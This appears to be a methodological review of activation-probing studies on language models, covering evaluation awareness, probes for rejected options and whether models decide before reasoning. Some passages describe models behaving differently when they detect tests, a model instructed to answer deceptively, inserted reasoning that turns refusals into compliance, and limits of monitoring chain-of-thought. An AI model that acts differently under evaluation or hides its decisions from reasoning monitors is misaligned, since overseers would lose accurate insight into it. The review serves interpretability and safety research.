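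They could also compare prompts within a single dataset, since the model marked some with the symbol and not others. Four directions from contrasting framings, all computed on the original model, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 over four datasets. All four were below chance on users' messages. One reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but 0.44 to 0.49 on the other three datasets. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe, which Donnelly and colleagues trained on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests, had a median AUROC of 0.66.

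The probes may have failed because fine-tuning moved the signal away from where they look for it. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because it follows cues that a prompt is a test question but not suspicions about a user's intentions. Even so, steering toward evaluation along one of the failing directions raised the share of marked replies to harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way cut it to 0.2%. Steering along a direction can therefore change a behavior even if the direction doesn't predict when the behavior occurs on its own.

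### Differences that remain

A matched pair must differ somewhere, or the model would give the same answer to both prompts. A probe may then learn that difference instead of the property the researcher had in mind. Noël tested this with six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary one gave 36 contrasts around identical tasks, so only the wording of the framings varied.

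Two directions computed from the same contrast on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different contrasts had a similarity of 0.37. Using more tasks therefore makes the direction more precise but no less dependent on the wording. Whether larger models seemed more aware of tests also depended on the framing. Across the 36 contrasts, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. These correlations come from only four models of one family, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other families.

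Noël also checked published scores for a direction built from 204 pairs of questions that differed only in the answer letter. As a control, Noël reversed the sign of randomly chosen pairs before averaging, which destroys the direction's meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Each score is the best result over all layers, so the control's layer must be chosen in the same way as the real direction's.

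A researcher can make a probe less dependent on one wording by using many framings and testing it on framings left out of its training. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models would need about nine framings, even assuming that models differ as much as published scores suggest.

Matching also controls only for features the designer thought of. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes two cases from its own datasets. In a collection of homepages, balancing removed the influence of topic, but related snapshots still appeared in both the training and test sets. In a collection of creative writing, a standard message from a moderator bot remained after lengths were matched and duplicates removed. A list of the short word sequences that best separated the two classes would have exposed the message immediately, so the paper recommends checking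 the most predictive features both before and after balancing.

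## Can a probe read the option that a model rejects?

A model that answers A instead of B may have predicted the consequences of both options, or it may have chosen A without representing B's consequences. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have searched the activations for information about the rejected option. This search needs matched prompts, because a probe can often predict the rejected option from the chosen one.

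Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025) found signs that models keep track of unused options. They trained small transformers to find a path between two points of a graph from a list of its connections. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy. When the model took one correct path, its activations on the prompt held 1.45 to 7.60 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy, depending on the path length and the training method. But the two correct paths were equally good, so the model had no reason to reject either. A model that marks every point leading to the goal could produce this result before choosing a path.

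*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between how uncertain a model is at a given token of its reasoning and how easily researchers can steer it there. That result also concerns options that are still open, whereas Sion asks about an option that the model is about to turn down.

### Two actions, two branches

Sion's prompts describe small artificial worlds. Actions A and B each lead into a separate branch of states with arbitrary names. The prompt lists which state follows which and the reward at the end of each branch, and the model has to name the action that leads to the larger reward. In a smaller example, A leads to *kel*, *kel* to *dor*, and *dor* to a reward of 9, while B leads to *tor*, *tor* to *mip*, and *mip* to a reward of 4. The model should answer A. The probe has to identify the second state on B's branch,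 *mip*, from the activation at the pre-generation position.

In the main experiment, each branch has three intermediate states before its end, and the target is again the second state on the rejected branch. Sion originally chose the last state, but an audit of 300 pilot worlds showed that it always had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could name it without following any path.

We can conclude little from a failed probe if the model cannot do the task. Three models failed Sion's screening, choosing correctly 55% to 61% of the time in worlds with two-step branches. In a separate check, Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in all 60 worlds with two-step branches and in 48 of 60 worlds with four-step branches.

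The probe gives each candidate state *c* the score

*s*(*c*) = *z*ᵀ*U* · *V*ᵀ*e*(*c*),

where *z* is the activation and *e*(*c*) is the vector that the model looks up for the state's name before its first layer. The learned matrices *U* and *V* reduce both vectors to eight numbers, and the score is the dot product of the results. The probe picks the candidate with the highest score. Sion tested it on pairs of worlds that differ in the rejected branch but have the same best action, and counted a pair only if the probe named the right state in both worlds. With six candidates, independent random guesses would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or 0.028.

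### The preregistered test

Sion preregistered this test, fixing the probe, the baselines and the success criterion before seeing the test data. The probe had to beat each of four baselines on 293 pairs of new worlds, with the 95% interval for each lead above zero.

| Predictor | What it uses | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activation and state names | 0.020 |
| Prompt average | Average of the vectors for the prompt's tokens | 0.000 |
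| Permuted labels | Same as the probe, but trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 |
| Other states first | Probes for four other states, then a guess between the remaining two | about 0.020 |
| Text and choice | Seven features of the text and the model's actual choice | 0.195 |

The probe did no better than guessing, and a predictor that used no activations was right almost ten times as often. That predictor receives the model's choice as well as the prompt, so it is not a prompt-only baseline. The choice reveals which branch the model rejected.

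The probe may have failed because the activations contain no information about the rejected branch, or because it cannot read that information. To find out which, Sion ran further experiments on the data used to develop the probe. Linear probes read the model's choice with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer, so the activations themselves were sound. But the original probe could not even identify the state that the chosen action leads to, although that state is named explicitly in the prompt. Its failure on the rejected branch therefore does not show whether the activations contain information about that branch.

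The weak point was the vector for each state's name, which is the same in every prompt and so contains no information about the rules. Sion replaced it with the activation where a rule in the prompt names the state as its destination. With these contextual vectors, the probe identified the state after the chosen action 96% of the time. In its best configuration, it correctly identified the target on the rejected branch in both worlds for 69% of pairs.

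### Finding the rejected state by elimination

A probe can reach that 69% using only information about the chosen path, so the score alone does not show that the model represents the path it rejects. Exactly two states lie two steps from the start, one on each branch (*dor* and *mip* in the miniature). A probe that identifies *dor* as the second state on the chosen branch can output *mip* by elimination, with no information about what happens after action B.

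Sion tested a control that works this way, by predicting the chosen branch's second state and then naming the other one. The control was right on 0.818 of the pairs, compared with 0.688 for the probe. The probe may not have used elimination, but its score isn't evidence that it used anything else. Once a predictor knows the two names and which of them is on the chosen branch, the target is fully determined, so the activations can't improve the prediction. More data would not have helped, and Sion abandoned a second confirmatory test that was ready to run.

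The same problem affects any decision with two options. If a model either refuses or complies, a probe for the option it rejects is just the probe for its choice with the sign reversed. With more options, the model's choice gives only partial information about its second choice. In a question with four options, knowing the first choice raises the chance of guessing the second from 25% to 33%, so the right chance level for a probe of the second choice is 33%.

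### Changing only the rejected branch

Sion then redesigned the worlds so that the choice no longer determined the target. Each branch now forks after its first state. One continuation leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the probe has to find which continuation on the rejected branch leads to the reward. Each world has a partner in which the two continuations trade places. In the miniature, where *gan* now leads to the reward and *wex* to the dead end, a pair looks like this:

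| Rules about B's branch | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the prompt | B leads to *tor*; *tor* leads to *mip* or *sul* | the same |
| Later in the prompt | *mip* leads to *gan*; *sul* leads to *wex* | *sul* leads to *gan*; *mip* leads to *wex* |
| Continuation that leads to the reward | *mip* | *sul* |

The best action, the chosen branch and the list of names are the same in both worlds, and each name occurs equally often. Sion had to lengthen the dead ends to make the counts equal, because in earlier versions the answer could be inferred from how often a name occurred.

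The order of the rules also matters, because the probe takes its vectors for *mip* and *sul* from the earlier lines, which later rules cannot affect. The vectors are therefore identical in the two worlds. Sion checked 1,000 pairs, and they matched bit for bit.

A decoder limited to the model's choice and the two name vectors therefore cannot beat 50% accuracy, averaged over the two worlds. Its inputs are the same in both worlds, so a deterministic decoder gives the same answer in both, just as the prompt-only predictor does for two fine-tuned copies of a model. If that answer is *mip*, it is right in world 1 and wrong in world 2. A decoder that answers *mip* at random with probability *q* is right with probability *q* in world 1 and 1 − *q* in world 2, which also average to one half.

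The bound requires both worlds of every pair to stay in the analysis. If a researcher drops some worlds, for example because the model chose the wrong action, but keeps their partners, the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

The pre-generation position comes after the changed rules, so its activation can differ between the worlds. Any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from that activation. Even then, it would not show that the model followed B's branch forward, because the model could also have worked backward from the reward.

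### Checking that the probe works

Sion's first run of the new design used 2,000 worlds, and the probe's accuracy on the rejected branch was 0.479. Sion had also included a positive control, a task that any working probe should be able to do. The probe had to identify which of 12 states the chosen action leads to, with at least 0.80 accuracy. Its accuracy on this task was only 0.399, so Sion classified the rejected-branch result as inconclusive.

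Sion had chosen the layer unreliably, by comparing scores that were all near chance, and had trained the probe on too few examples. At a better layer, the probe's accuracy on the positive control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 worlds to 852. Sion added 3,000 worlds and chose the layer using the positive control, without looking at the rejected branch. The final scores come from families of worlds that were not used to train the probe.

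| What the probe had to find | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| State that the chosen action leads to | 0.083 | 0.886 |
| Rewarded continuation, chosen branch | 0.5 | 0.756 |
| Rewarded continuation, rejected branch, changed rules after the names | 0.5 | 0.521 |
| Rewarded continuation, rejected branch, changed rules before the names | 0.5 | 0.703 |

When the changed rules came after the names, the probe's accuracy on the rejected branch was not significantly above chance (*p* = 0.18). When they came first, its accuracy was 0.703, but the name vectors can then differ between the worlds, so the 50% bound no longer applies. A decoder that used only the name vectors scored 0.445, and the best of three controls that did not combine the full activation with the names scored 0.517. The probe therefore seems to have needed both the full activation and the names, although Sion trained the controls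 on a mixture of world types and did not check how well they could do on these pairs.

The difference may possibly arise because the model doesn't need to store the rejected continuation at the end of the prompt. To answer, it only has to know which action leads to the larger reward. If it reads the rules about *gan* and *wex* first, it can mark *mip* or *sul* as promising when it reaches the name. Sion's data do not test this explanation.

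The two positive controls are also not equally convincing. In earlier experiments, a decoder given only the model's choice and the contextual vectors perfectly named the state after the chosen action, so the score of 0.886 shows that the probe can match a choice to a name, which is easier than working out where a continuation leads. The score of 0.756 comes from a task much closer to the one in question, but it pools all types of world, including those in which the name vectors could help. Only 26 families of worlds allow a test on the chosen branch with identical vectors. The probe scored 0.712 on them (95% interval 0.596 to 0.827), and Sion selected this group after seeing the main results. The gap between the chosen and rejected branches is therefore a hypothesis to test in a new study.

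### What counts as chance for a pair

Sion originally planned to count a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds, and to compare the success rate with 0.25, the chance level if the probe's two answers were independent. But a probe may detect that *mip* and *sul* have traded places in the rules, and so give opposite answers in the two worlds, without distinguishing which arrangement leads to the reward. Such a probe would get both answers right in half of the pairs.

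| Probe with no useful information | Both right | One right | Neither right | Accuracy per world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both worlds | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Two independent guesses | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always opposite answers | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In Sion's simulation of a probe that always gives opposite answers, the planned rule produced a false positive every time. The mistake can also hide a real signal, because a probe that tends to repeat its answer will score below 0.25 on pairs even if it is slightly better than chance in each world.

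In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) note that the mean accuracy over pairs of answers equals the share of pairs with both right plus half the share with exactly one right. The mean alone therefore does not determine how often both are right. They asked GPT-5-mini the same ordering questions in two equivalent phrasings. It got both right in 54.6% of pairs and exactly one right in 32.9%, for a mean accuracy of 71%. If the two answers were independent at that accuracy, both would be right in about 50% of pairs.

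*More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* makes the same point with coin flips. If five fair flips tend to land the same way, each still comes up heads half the time, but all five come up heads more than 1 time in 32, the rate for independent flips.

Sion corrected the rule before recording any activations for the new design. The corrected test uses the accuracy per world, which is 50% in every row of the table. For each family of related worlds, it computes the probe's average accuracy minus 50%. If the probe has no information, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the test randomly flips the signs of the families' differences many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. For the rejected branch, this happened in about 18% of cases (*p* = 0.18). On simulated data without any signal, the corrected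 test gave false positives 2.5% of the time for independent guesses and 2.2% for opposite ones, close to the intended 2.5%.

### When a null result is informative

A null result is evidence of absence only if the method would have found the signal had it been there. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a measurement that failed this requirement. It tested whether directions linked to refusal lie within a set of directions linked to moral content, at the last token of the prompt in OLMo-3-7B. The positive controls, which were directions known to concern moral content, scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 that only 5% of random directions exceed. A low score for refusal at that position would therefore not have been evidence that the refusal directions lie outside the set.

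Small samples can also make an effect look absent. Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning into the output of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, to excuse a harmful request, and none of 7 refusals turned into compliance. A true rate of about 40% could still produce that result. When the excuses varied in strength, the strongest turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance.

Sion's result is stronger on both counts, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. The 95% interval for the rejected branch runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so it is unlikely that this probe could read a strong signal at layer 40 of the pre-generation position, though a weak signal is still plausible. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 families would detect a true lead of 0.02 only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run it. By the usual formula, detecting such a lead 80% of the time would take roughly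 1,900 families.

The result also doesn't rule out information that this kind of probe can't extract, or that the model holds at other tokens. *Excess Separability* (2026) states that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point.

*Before the Choice* is a single-author preprint that covers one model and one family of artificial tasks. Only the failed test with the original probe was preregistered and run on sealed data. The diagnosis, the elimination control and the results of the redesigned experiment are exploratory, although Sion fixed the criteria for the positive controls before recording the additional data.

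Sion kept only worlds in which the model chose the better action, so the rejected branch was always the worse one. If the probe had succeeded, it might have been reading which branch of the graph leads to the smaller reward rather than which one the model rejected. Only worlds in which the model chose the worse action could separate these two possibilities, and Sion excluded all of them, about 1,000 of the 4,800 worlds in the preregistered test.

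## Have reasoning models decided before they start to reason?

Sion's probe searched for the option a model rejects, but other researchers report that a probe can identify the option it will choose before it writes any reasoning. If they are right, the reasoning may only justify an answer the model already has, and people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would learn little about how it decided. The claim rests on probes at the pre-generation position, so the tests described so far apply directly.

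### Two studies that find early decisions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. (The first version, from March 2026, was titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*.) The models had to say whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from clues about the order of objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activation at the last colon.

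The probe is simpler than logistic regression. Cox and colleagues took the activations from 500 training prompts, separately averaged those that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction *w*. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and *w*. They also randomized which answer was option (A), so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

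| AUROC of the probe | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical order | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

Each score is the best over all layers on the 500 test prompts, which inflates scores near 0.7 but hardly affects those near 1.

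Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of *w* to one layer's activation at every token of the reply, pushing the model away from an answer it had originally gotten right. The answers often flipped, and for every model and task they flipped more often than with random vectors of the same length at right angles to *w*. The random vectors also flipped answers, at rates that generally leveled off near 50%, as expected of a model reduced to guessing between two options, so a 50% flip rate would prove little without this comparison.

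These five models follow instructions but were not trained specifically to reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two that were, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. The models had to decide whether to call a tool listed in the prompt, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first token of reasoning, logistic regression probes predicted this decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. These early probes agreed with probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

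Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with the difference between the average activations before a tool call and before a reply without one. They subtracted it to suppress tool calls and added it to induce them. The table shows the share of 100 held-out decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

| Model | When2Call, suppress | When2Call, induce | BFCL, suppress | BFCL, induce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
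| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar length that separates "true" from "false" in an unrelated logic task, and this flipped no decisions.

The steered models often made up a justification. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it cannot play music. When steered toward a tool call, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

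### What the prompt could give away

The table lists the checks that each study reports, together with those in *Why2Speak*, whose comparison with a TF-IDF classifier came up earlier.

| Check | Cox and colleagues | Esakkiraja and colleagues | *Why2Speak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the prompt's text | none | none | TF-IDF |
| Matched or grouped prompts | random order of options only | none | comparisons within one type of conversation |
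| Separate score on the model's wrong answers | none | none | none |
| Layer chosen on separate data | no | no | yes |
| Control direction for steering | random directions | one unrelated direction | no steering |
| Reasoning removed or altered | yes | removed, for Qwen3-4B only | yes |

The missing text classifier matters most for the anachronism and social-norms tasks, where the probes were almost perfect and words alone could give the answer. One anachronism question has a man speaking into his iPhone during the Second World War battle of Iwo Jima, and a word-counting classifier could learn that modern gadgets go with "yes". A social-norms input can be as short as "Keeping things clean", which most readers would approve of because of the words it contains.

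The sports questions are harder to explain this way. Whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible depends on whether the athlete and the action belong to the same sport. A linear classifier on single words can't check this, just as it couldn't combine "refund" and "replacement". Four of the five probes scored above 0.9 on these questions, which is the best evidence in the study that the models had worked something out before they began to reason. Another language model that knows who plays which sport could probably make the same judgment, so the signal need not be specific to the model that answers.

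The benchmarks in the tool-calling study allow shortcuts. Esakkiraja and colleagues built their BFCL test from two collections, one of requests that the listed tools can handle and one of requests that they can't. A probe that only recognizes which collection a request came from would predict many of the decisions. In When2Call, some prompts list no tools, and checking for an empty list might predict what the model does on those. Nobody has measured how well such rules would predict the model's decisions.

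Neither study reports separately on questions that the models got wrong, but a limit on how well a predictor could do by knowing only the correct answers can be calculated from the figures Cox and colleagues published. For a predictor that outputs only "yes" or "no", the AUROC is the average of its accuracy on the cases where the model answers "yes" and its accuracy on those where the model answers "no". If the model is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, a predictor that always gives the correct answer has an AUROC of at most 1 − *e*/2. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 67.2% of the anachronism questions right, so the limit is 1 − 0.328/2 = 0.84, and the probe reached 0.988.

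The probes exceed this limit for all five models on both anachronisms and social norms. Unless many of the counted errors were replies without a readable answer, the probes must follow the models' answers even when those are wrong. This makes the result stronger than one that a probe for the correct answer could produce. But the probes may still be detecting a cue that misleads the model rather than its answer, since they would score the same on a model that reacts too strongly to gadget names.

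Cox and colleagues also tested how much the answers depend on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, which supports the view that the models did not need the reasoning for these questions. But when the researchers inserted reasoning that led to the wrong answer, 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, although the probe had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. The early answer is therefore closer to a default that reasoning can change than to a final decision.

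### A study that compared probes with the text

*Why2Speak* asks Qwen3-8B to follow a conversation between several people and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at only about 13% of the moments in the full dataset. Many silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, while those for speaking came from constructed scenarios, so a probe trained on the full dataset could succeed by telling the two sources apart. The main comparison therefore uses only one type of scenario, where the wording is much more alike.

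| Predictor of the model's decision | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF classifier on the prompt | 0.631 |
| Probe before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Probes 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Probe at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

Before the model began reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, which was 0.033 higher than the text classifier. The standard deviations of the two scores were 0.034 and 0.053, so the true difference may be zero. Nearly all of the probe's success at this point could come from the wording of the conversation, although its score alone would have suggested a weak early decision.

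Each scenario contains one of five kinds of gap in the group's knowledge, such as a factual error that needs correcting. Before the reasoning began, a probe on the activations identified the kind of gap with a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 20% for guessing and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, balanced accuracy had fallen to 34%. This suggests that the activations first represent the situation and that the decision emerges during the reasoning, probably late.

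The method can detect an early decision in a different version of the model. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to decide at once, without reasoning, a probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for prediction from the text. This is a useful but easy check, because the fine-tuned model writes its decision as the next token. It doesn't show that the probe would find a decision the model was going to express hundreds of tokens later.

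The jump at the end of the reasoning may come from the text the model has just written, which the TF-IDF classifier never saw. Changing the reasoning gives better evidence that it contributes to the decision. Without reasoning, the original model spoke up in 98.9% of the moments when it should have been silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned. Part of this difference comes from the format, since replacing the second half of the reasoning with meaningless filler changed even more decisions than removing that half. But keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back toward the original ones by a modest but statistically reliable amount.

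These results concern 196 synthetic examples and one model. On complete conversations, the probe found a modest early signal beyond what the text provided. *Why2Speak* therefore does not refute the two other studies, which used different models and tasks and had much higher scores, but it shows why those scores need a text baseline.

### What steering can show

Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both use steering to show that their probes found more than a correlation. Steering rules out the possibility that a probe detects a feature that doesn't affect the model's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the probe's direction represents the decision or something in the prompt that the decision depends on.

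Suppose a model receives a request, reasons about whether it could lead to harm, and refuses if it could. Before the reasoning, one direction in its activations encodes whether the request mentions a weapon. This direction predicts refusals well because requests that mention weapons are usually dangerous. If a researcher adds the direction while the model answers a question about baking bread, the model may reason about a danger that isn't there and refuse. Steering would then have changed whether the model refuses, even though the model had not decided before it began to reason.

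| Test | The direction holds the decision | The direction holds a feature that the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the answer before the reasoning | yes | yes |
| Adding the direction flips the answer | yes | yes |
| Adding a random or unrelated direction does nothing | yes | yes |
| The probe still works among prompts that share the feature | yes | no |

Only the last test separates the model's decision from features of the prompt, and it requires matched or grouped prompts. The unrelated true-or-false direction shows that the effect is specific to directions connected with tool calls, but a direction that represents "one of these tools fits the request" would pass the same test.

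In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements are true. A direction in layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's own answers were factually correct only 40% of the time. The direction therefore tracked the truth of the statement much better than it could have tracked the model's answer. Removing it from the activations still flipped 18% of the answers. So a direction can be easy to read and can influence the answer even when it represents a property of the input.

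Their main experiment concerns which parts of the direction have this effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a sum of a few learned features, here chosen from 16,384. The probe's score is then approximately

*w* · *x* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*w* · *d*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active and *d*ᵢ is its direction. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of *w* · *d*ᵢ, which measures how much the probe depends on them, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Of the top 100 features in each ranking, only 12 were the same, although chance would give fewer than one.

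Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped about 1%. The probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as the shared ones did. Some of the features a probe uses may therefore have little influence on the model, even when the probe's direction as a whole does influence it. If steering with the whole direction flips the answer, a small part of that direction may be responsible.

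The gap between the groups was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The experiment also covers only one model and one layer. Probe features chosen by a different method, which took into account how active they were, flipped 17.6% of the answers, so the probe does contain information about what the model uses, but its weights alone are a poor guide to it.

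Where the steering vector is added also matters for the claim about early decisions. Cox and colleagues added theirs only to tokens after the prompt, so the activation that the probe uses never changed. They acknowledge that the vector may have directly biased the final answer token, and they leave a test that stops steering before that token to future work. Esakkiraja and colleagues added theirs both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated text. Neither experiment steered the model only before it started to reason.

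The added vectors were also large. Adding *w* once moves the average "no" activation to the average "yes" activation. Cox and colleagues added 2 to 20 times *w*. Esakkiraja and colleagues added 4 to 12 times *w*, or up to 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, since that model's activations are much larger. Adding 4 times *w* flipped only 6% to 16% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned. If the direction alone fixed the decision, a much smaller vector should usually have been enough to flip it. But a model may store a decision in several places, so a weak effect at one layer doesn't prove that there was no decision.

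Qwen3-4B's decisions flipped more often when it reasoned than when it did not, in all four conditions. When the model reasons, the added vector acts on many more tokens, and each distorted sentence can influence the next. Some of the effect therefore probably passes through the reasoning, which would be surprising if the reasoning only rationalized a decision the model had already made.

Cox and colleagues argue the other way. The steered model sometimes stated correct facts and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. They argue that if steering worked by changing the reasoning, the reasoning should have supported the new answer. But a vector that directly favors "yes" at the final answer token would produce the same mismatch, whether or not the model had an answer before it began reasoning.

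They also cite invented facts, such as the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, as evidence that steering leaves the ability to reason intact. A language model sorted a random sample of 200 flipped replies by whether their premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. It found that 47 had false premises that supported the answer, 40 had true premises that did not, and 108 had false premises that did not. More than half of the sample was incoherent, which fits damaged reasoning better than a model defending a decision.

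They interpret the directions cautiously. When they translated the directions into words, they found general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions, rather than labels for the answers. They suggest that these concepts, applied to a particular question, amount to an answer. That is reasonable for a question like "Is this sentence plausible?", because judging the sentence implausible answers the question. For a tool call, the concept and the decision can differ more easily, because a model can represent that a tool fits the request and still decide, after reasoning, that it needs more information from the user.

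### Easy and hard questions

The best evidence for early answers comes from questions that the models can answer without reasoning. On anachronisms and social norms, reasoning barely improved most models' accuracy, and the probes were almost perfect. The probes did much worse on logical order, where reasoning helped most overall. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answers to logic questions while they reason.

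The results for individual models complicate this conclusion.

| Logical order | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

Reasoning did not help Gemma 2 2B, yet its probe was the weakest. A likely reason is that the model was often close to guessing and Cox and colleagues sampled its answers at random, which left little for any probe to predict. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the strongest probe. Its activations may already have contained some of the information that the reasoning later used. We therefore can't conclude from a low score on a hard task that the model decides during its reasoning, or from a high score that the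 reasoning has no effect.

Reasoning models show a similar contrast. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other tasks than the probes for the five smaller models. Steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks, even anachronisms, where the probe could decode the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) studies two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy questions that mainly require recall, probes could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could predict it from the written reasoning. The paper contrasts this with genuine reasoning on difficult, multistep science questions. Its probes read activations during the reasoning, so the monitor serves as a text baseline. The probes' lead on easy questions shows that activations can reveal the answer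 before the written reasoning does.

A probe may also predict success on hard problems when no answer is present. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. David takes this as a sign that the model assesses its chances of success early on.

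Much of that score could come from difficulty. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of 0.77. Within the groups, the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones. These scores are well above chance, but each group still mixes two levels of difficulty. David compared the probe with the length of the reasoning so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token, which together reached at most 0.59. He did not train a classifier on the problem text.

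David stopped every solution after 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. If most of these were unfinished, the probe was partly predicting which problems take long to solve. A model's activations can reflect a problem's length or difficulty even if the model has not yet worked out the answer.

For easy questions, the evidence suggests that something close to the final answer is often available before the reasoning starts, and that removing the reasoning usually doesn't change the answer. For most of the tasks, no one has tested whether the activations reveal more than a good reader could guess from the question. For hard questions, the published probes support the weaker claim that early activations contain some information about how the attempt will turn out.

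The most informative questions would be those on which reasoning changes the model's answer. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical order rose by 24 points with reasoning, so its answer must have changed on at least 24% of the questions, about 120 of the 500 in the test set. A probe that detects the answer the model would have given without reasoning must mispredict the final answer on all of these questions, because there are only two options. If the probe predicts those final answers correctly, it has picked up information about the result of the reasoning. Cox and colleagues do not report the probe's accuracy on these questions, although their experiment produced most of the data needed to calculate it.
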